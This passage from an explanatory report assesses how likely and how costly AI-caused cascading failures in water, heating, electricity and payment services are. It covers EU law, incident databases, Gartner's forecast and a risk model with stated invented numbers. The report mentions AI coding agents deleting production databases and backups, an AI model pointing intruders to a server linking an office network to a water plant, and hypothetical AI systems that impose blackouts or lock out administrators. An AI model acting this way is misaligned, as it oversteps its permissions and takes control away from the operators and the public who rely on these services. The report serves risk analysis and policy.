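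In an offline card payment, the terminal checks the card's chip without contacting the bank, records the purchase and sends it when the connection returns. The bank or the shop accepts the risk that the account is empty, so the bank limits offline spending. If all 150,000 account holders in the example city spent €50 offline in a day and 2% of them lacked the money, the loss would be €150,000.

Cash works both in an outage and when a fraud model blocks one customer. Offline payments help in an outage but usually not with a block, because the network is still working, so the terminal contacts the bank and the bank refuses the payment.

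### EU law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems in essential services as high-risk, which brings strict duties. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes these as AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They are classed as high-risk because their failure could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

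According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the duties for high-risk systems include documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, but developers must design the system so that people can oversee it. Where relevant, this includes built-in limits that the system cannot override. The people in charge need the training and authority to step in.

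None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that it moved the start date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the date moved because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. The new date is fixed, so companies should not plan on a further extension.

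Many AI systems in these sectors will never be classed as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway", because a system must, among other conditions, be intended as a safety component. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that AI built into machinery is now outside the Act's direct high-risk rules.

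Applied to the example city, these conditions would probably have the following results from December 2027.

| AI system | Probable position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sets the waterworks' production | High-risk if intended as a safety component; perhaps outside if sold only to save energy |
| Sorts the waterworks' alarms | Same test, with a stronger case because it can hide a warning |
| Controls heating valves | Same test |
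| Decides on credit cards | High-risk, because it assesses creditworthiness |
| Freezes accounts it suspects of fraud | Outside the credit category, which exempts fraud detection |

Strict legal duties therefore apply to a bank's model that refuses someone a new credit card, but not to one that freezes their account, even though the refusal leaves them with the money they have. The failures in the example city would suggest nearly the opposite.

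Banks and payment companies also have to follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They must manage the risks of their computer systems, test those systems, report major incidents, prepare for the failure of a supplier and assess whether they depend too much on one supplier. These rules are well suited to outages, but less so to cases where a fraud model runs normally and blocks the wrong people.

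### Voluntary guidance and the gaps in the law

In the United States, federal guidance on AI in plants is voluntary, as CISA and its partners state in their December 2025 document. Operators must still meet some rules about results, such as Virginia's minimum water pressure, whether AI or people control the pumps. But the pressure rule takes effect only after the pressure has fallen, and it doesn't require operators to test software updates before installing them.

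EU law also leaves several defences to operators and households. The AI Act's high-risk duties concern the AI system itself, so they do not require a water company to keep its tanks full or a heating company to buy from a second supplier. The EU's 2022 directive on critical entities requires proportionate measures to keep essential services running, but it does not specify how many hours a tank or generator must last. Neither law requires households to keep cash, which may be the only reserve a family can use if a fraud model freezes its account.

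The AI Act also mostly exempts systems already in use. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A private heating company that installs valve software in November 2027 could therefore run it for 20 years without meeting the Act's duties for high-risk systems, unless the software's design changes significantly.

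## How likely such a cascade is

As of early December 2026, no known public report describes an autonomous AI system cutting off water, heating or payments for a whole population without an attacker. AI agents have deleted live systems, and failures without AI have spread from one service to another, but nobody has documented both in one incident. Any estimate of the likelihood therefore depends on incomplete records and assumptions about how well the barriers hold.

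### What the incident databases contain

Three public databases collect cases in which AI contributed to harm: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two thirds come from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports about the same event.

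None of the entries closest to the subject records a failure of autonomous AI that cut people off from an essential service. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) covers energy and water systems, but the harm came from hackers who used AI as a tool. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes batteries, generators and cooling units that wore out early because AI data centres draw power so unevenly, but no decision by an AI system caused the damage. The AI Incident Database lists smart beds that overheated and locked in position during Amazon's 2025 outage, but the trouble began with Amazon's servers and did not affect a heating service. The Kiro and PocketOS agents did act on their own, but neither interrupted an essential service.

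### How much a clean record proves

The databases can contain only incidents that someone has made public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases from news articles, while companies keep their more detailed records to themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. City-owned waterworks do not file reports with the SEC.

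*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, says that voluntary, general-purpose databases lead to underreporting in critical infrastructure. In interviews for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people in financial services described a similar problem, with compliance teams learning of incidents from news links that colleagues pass around.

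A day without water in a city of 200,000 people would make the news, but AI's part in it would be much easier to miss. The utility in the example city could truthfully blame a faulty flow meter without mentioning the software that relied on the meter's readings. After the November 2026 outages, too, outsiders could not tell whether AI had written the code involved. Payment failures are even harder to track, because a fraud model can block thousands of customers without causing anything that looks like an outage.

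Some entries are also unreliable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a significant data loss, but Railway later restored the data. An AI system writes these summaries, and this one dates from the first days after the event.

The absence of recorded cases is therefore good evidence that no large outage has been openly traced to an autonomous AI system, but much weaker evidence that AI has played no part in the smaller outages that utilities attribute to a bad sensor or a software fault.

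### Gartner's prediction

The best-known forecast comes from the consulting company Gartner. In its press release *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (12 February 2026), Gartner predicts that this will happen by 2028 in one of the G20's 19 large countries. It means a mistake, not an attack, and its analyst Wam Voster mentions "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" as possible causes.

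Voster argues that modern AI models are so complex that even their developers cannot always predict what a small change in configuration will do. When such a model runs equipment, its unexpected behaviour has physical effects. In Gartner's example, a model that helps to balance a power grid mistakes ordinary demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. The company recommends an override that only authorised operators can use, tests on a full-scale digital copy of the system, and a way to reverse changes quickly.

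CybersecAsia objects that Gartner's prediction appeared in a press release, not in a study with a published method, and that security vendors can easily amplify such claims. Gartner offers clients a fuller report, but the public release gives no probability and doesn't define how large or long a shutdown must be to count. People will therefore probably argue over whether an event such as a two-hour power cut in one region fulfils the prediction.

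CybersecAsia also argues that disruptions rarely start from AI errors alone, and that automated accounts with too many permissions are the more immediate danger. Some of the experts it quotes run companies that sell security services, so they have an interest in that view, but the PocketOS deletion supports it. The argument is better as advice on prevention than as a reason to think Gartner is wrong, because an AI error combined with a carelessly granted permission can still cause an outage.

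Gartner's earlier forecasts give little reason for confidence. In a press release that also quoted Voster, Gartner (2021) predicted that by 2025 attackers would have used industrial control systems to harm or kill people. It put the financial impact of fatal attacks at more than $50 billion by 2023, and no publicly known attacks came near that. One bad estimate about attacks is weak evidence about accidents, but Gartner explained its reasoning no more fully in the 2026 release than in the 2021 one.

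Practitioners interviewed for Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026) find the warning plausible. Matt Morris, of Ghostline Strategies, doubts that an AI system watching a pressure valve would recognise a slow drift in the readings as a warning sign, as an experienced manager might. Sanchit Vir Gogia, of Greyhound Research, says an AI system becomes part of the control system as soon as it influences a physical process, even indirectly. These are reasons to expect failures, but none of the people quoted gives a probability or cites a case.

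A forecast about 19 countries can also come true while the event stays rare in each of them. If each country has a 1.8% chance of a shutdown each year, or about one shutdown in 55 years, there is a 50% chance of at least one shutdown somewhere within two years.

### The case for doubt

Plants have their own controllers and interlocks, so trouble in an office network or at a supplier does not automatically reach the pumps. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a recent attack that tested this separation. Between December 2025 and February 2026, intruders used commercial AI models to attack the water and drainage utility of the Monterrey area in Mexico. They had not set out to reach the control systems, but Anthropic's Claude identified a server connecting the office network to the plant as an important target. Their attempt to get in failed, and Dragos found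 no evidence that they had reached the plant.

Dragos adds that its investigations have not found attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models offer no new abilities specific to control systems. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* nonetheless counts the case as an incident because the intruders stole data from government systems, so an incident listed under water does not necessarily involve a loss of supply.

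The Monterrey case supports those who doubt that such a cascade is likely, because the barrier between the office network and the plant held. It also shows that an AI model inside an office network can find the way to the plant without being told where to look, which matters if an agent goes beyond its task. Separating the plant from the office network does not protect against a fault that arrives in an approved update.

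Doubters also point out that water and heat run out slowly and that crews can run many plants by hand. IT Brief Australia's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026) notes that engineers have long built manual intervention and fail-safe designs into automated plants. Minnesota's crews showed the value of manual control in July 2026. Wider autonomy weakens both points, because an AI system can use up the reserve of water or heat before anyone notices, and a plant that rarely needs its crew will tend to employ fewer people. Payments have no slow physical process to delay the effects of a failure.

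Most outages stay local. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects even a major AI-enabled cyberattack to hit only a few targets or one industry, because attackers would not waste their best tools on everything at once, according to Axios' *The Big One*. That reason doesn't apply to accidents, since a faulty update goes to every customer of the supplier. In the same article, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, describes a possible mix of attack and accident, in which a state that has broken into food or water systems unintentionally causes an outage by losing control of an AI agent there.

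Thapa and colleagues write that "empirical evidence remains sparse" on how AI failures spread between systems, partly because such cascades are hard to observe. They also warn that the number of sources they found on a topic reflects how much people have published about it, not how often it happens. The two sides therefore have unequal evidence. Doubters can point to crews, tanks and separate controls that have worked in real emergencies. Those who are more worried rely on mechanisms confirmed in failures without AI, such as a shared update that crashes systems at thousands of companies, and on the expectation that utilities will give AI more authority.

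### An estimate with invented numbers

Suppose that autonomous AI systems at one country's utilities and banks have ten serious failures a year. To become a cascade, a failure has to pass three barriers. It must get past the limits and the staff and interrupt a service, then spread to a second service, and then outlast the reserves, so that people go without. The expected number of cascades is:

cascades per year = failures per year × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

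Each p is the chance that a failure passes one barrier after passing those before it. With chances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 0.005 cascades a year, or one in 200 years. With 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 0.18 a year, or one in about six years.

| Chances of passing the three barriers | Cascades per year | One cascade every | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.005 | 200 years | 5% |
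| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 years | 18% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.06 | 17 years | 45% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.18 | 5.6 years | 83% |

Each change in the table is modest, but together they make a cascade 36 times as frequent. Two engineers who disagree slightly about each barrier can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to worry. If utilities double their use of autonomous AI and nothing else changes, the number of failures doubles, and so does the number of cascades.

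The barriers can also weaken together. Suppose there are ten AI failures a year, spread evenly, and three barriers that could stop each one from becoming a cascade. The barriers' chances of failing are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1 on most days, but 0.5 each on the 5% of days when it is very cold. Calculating the cold days separately gives one cascade in about 15 years, with about 93% of the risk falling on those 18 days a year. Multiplying the barriers' yearly average chances of failing (0.0725, 0.12 and 0.12) gives one in about 96 years, which misses most of the risk.

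A record with no cascades is only weak evidence about which estimate is right. If a country has had ten failures a year for five years, its chance of seeing no cascade was 97.5% under the lowest estimate and 41% under the highest, so five years without one favour the lowest estimate by about 2.4 to one. If the public would learn of AI's part in only one cascade out of four, five years with no known AI-caused cascade favour the lowest estimate by only 1.2 to one.

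Smaller failures would be far more informative. Under the lowest estimate, AI failures should interrupt a single service in the country about two or three times in five years, and under the highest about ten times. A complete register of such interruptions could show which estimate is closer to the truth long before a cascade happened. The EU's AI Act will require incident reports for high-risk systems. These will go to the authorities but, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, not to the public.

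### What a large blackout might cost

Some researchers have estimated how large such an event could be, but not how likely it is. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research searched 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough for such an estimate. In one, US utilities hand control of much of the grid to AI systems that pursue the wrong goal and impose widespread blackouts to keep the grid balanced.

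To price this, the researchers assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States goes unmet for three months. They multiply the missing electricity by the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers lose for each unit they do not receive:

low estimate: 82 million megawatt-hours × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

high estimate: 246 million megawatt-hours × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

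The average is $2.26 trillion. The Playbook misprints the low estimate as $0.82 billion. Its own figures give $0.82 trillion, the amount used in the average.

The assumptions matter more than the slip. The researchers take the value of lost load from outages of 8 to 16 hours and apply it to a three-month shortage. Over three months, the true value per unit could be lower, because businesses could move work to hours with power, or higher, because food stocks and generator fuel could run out. At the high end, the American share comes to $2.17 trillion, or about 30% of what the US economy produces in three months, for the loss of 15% of its electricity. That is possible, but severe for a scenario the researchers call conservative.

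Geography also makes the scenario less likely. No power line joins Europe to the United States, so a failure cannot spread through the grid from one to the other. Both would have to suffer the same fault, which makes the scenario mainly a common-cause failure.

The Playbook's other infrastructure scenario shows how rough such estimates are. In it, an AI security system locks out administrators, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. The Playbook puts the cost at between $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion by imagining that a hurricane like Sandy or Maria had struck the whole United States.

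Stix and colleagues say they do not estimate how likely any scenario is. They argue that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, since faults can occur even in AI systems with the right goals. But they give no date, so their claim would be consistent with a cascade that happens once in 200 years.

Like the spending figures in the inoperability model, a price based on the missing electricity can understate how much other services depend on electricity. In the example city's combined failure, the waterworks stops for two hours and loses about 1.25 megawatt-hours of supply, if pumping takes half a kilowatt-hour per cubic metre. By the Playbook's method, that loss is worth $12,500 to $19,000, but it leaves 10,000 people without water for almost a day.
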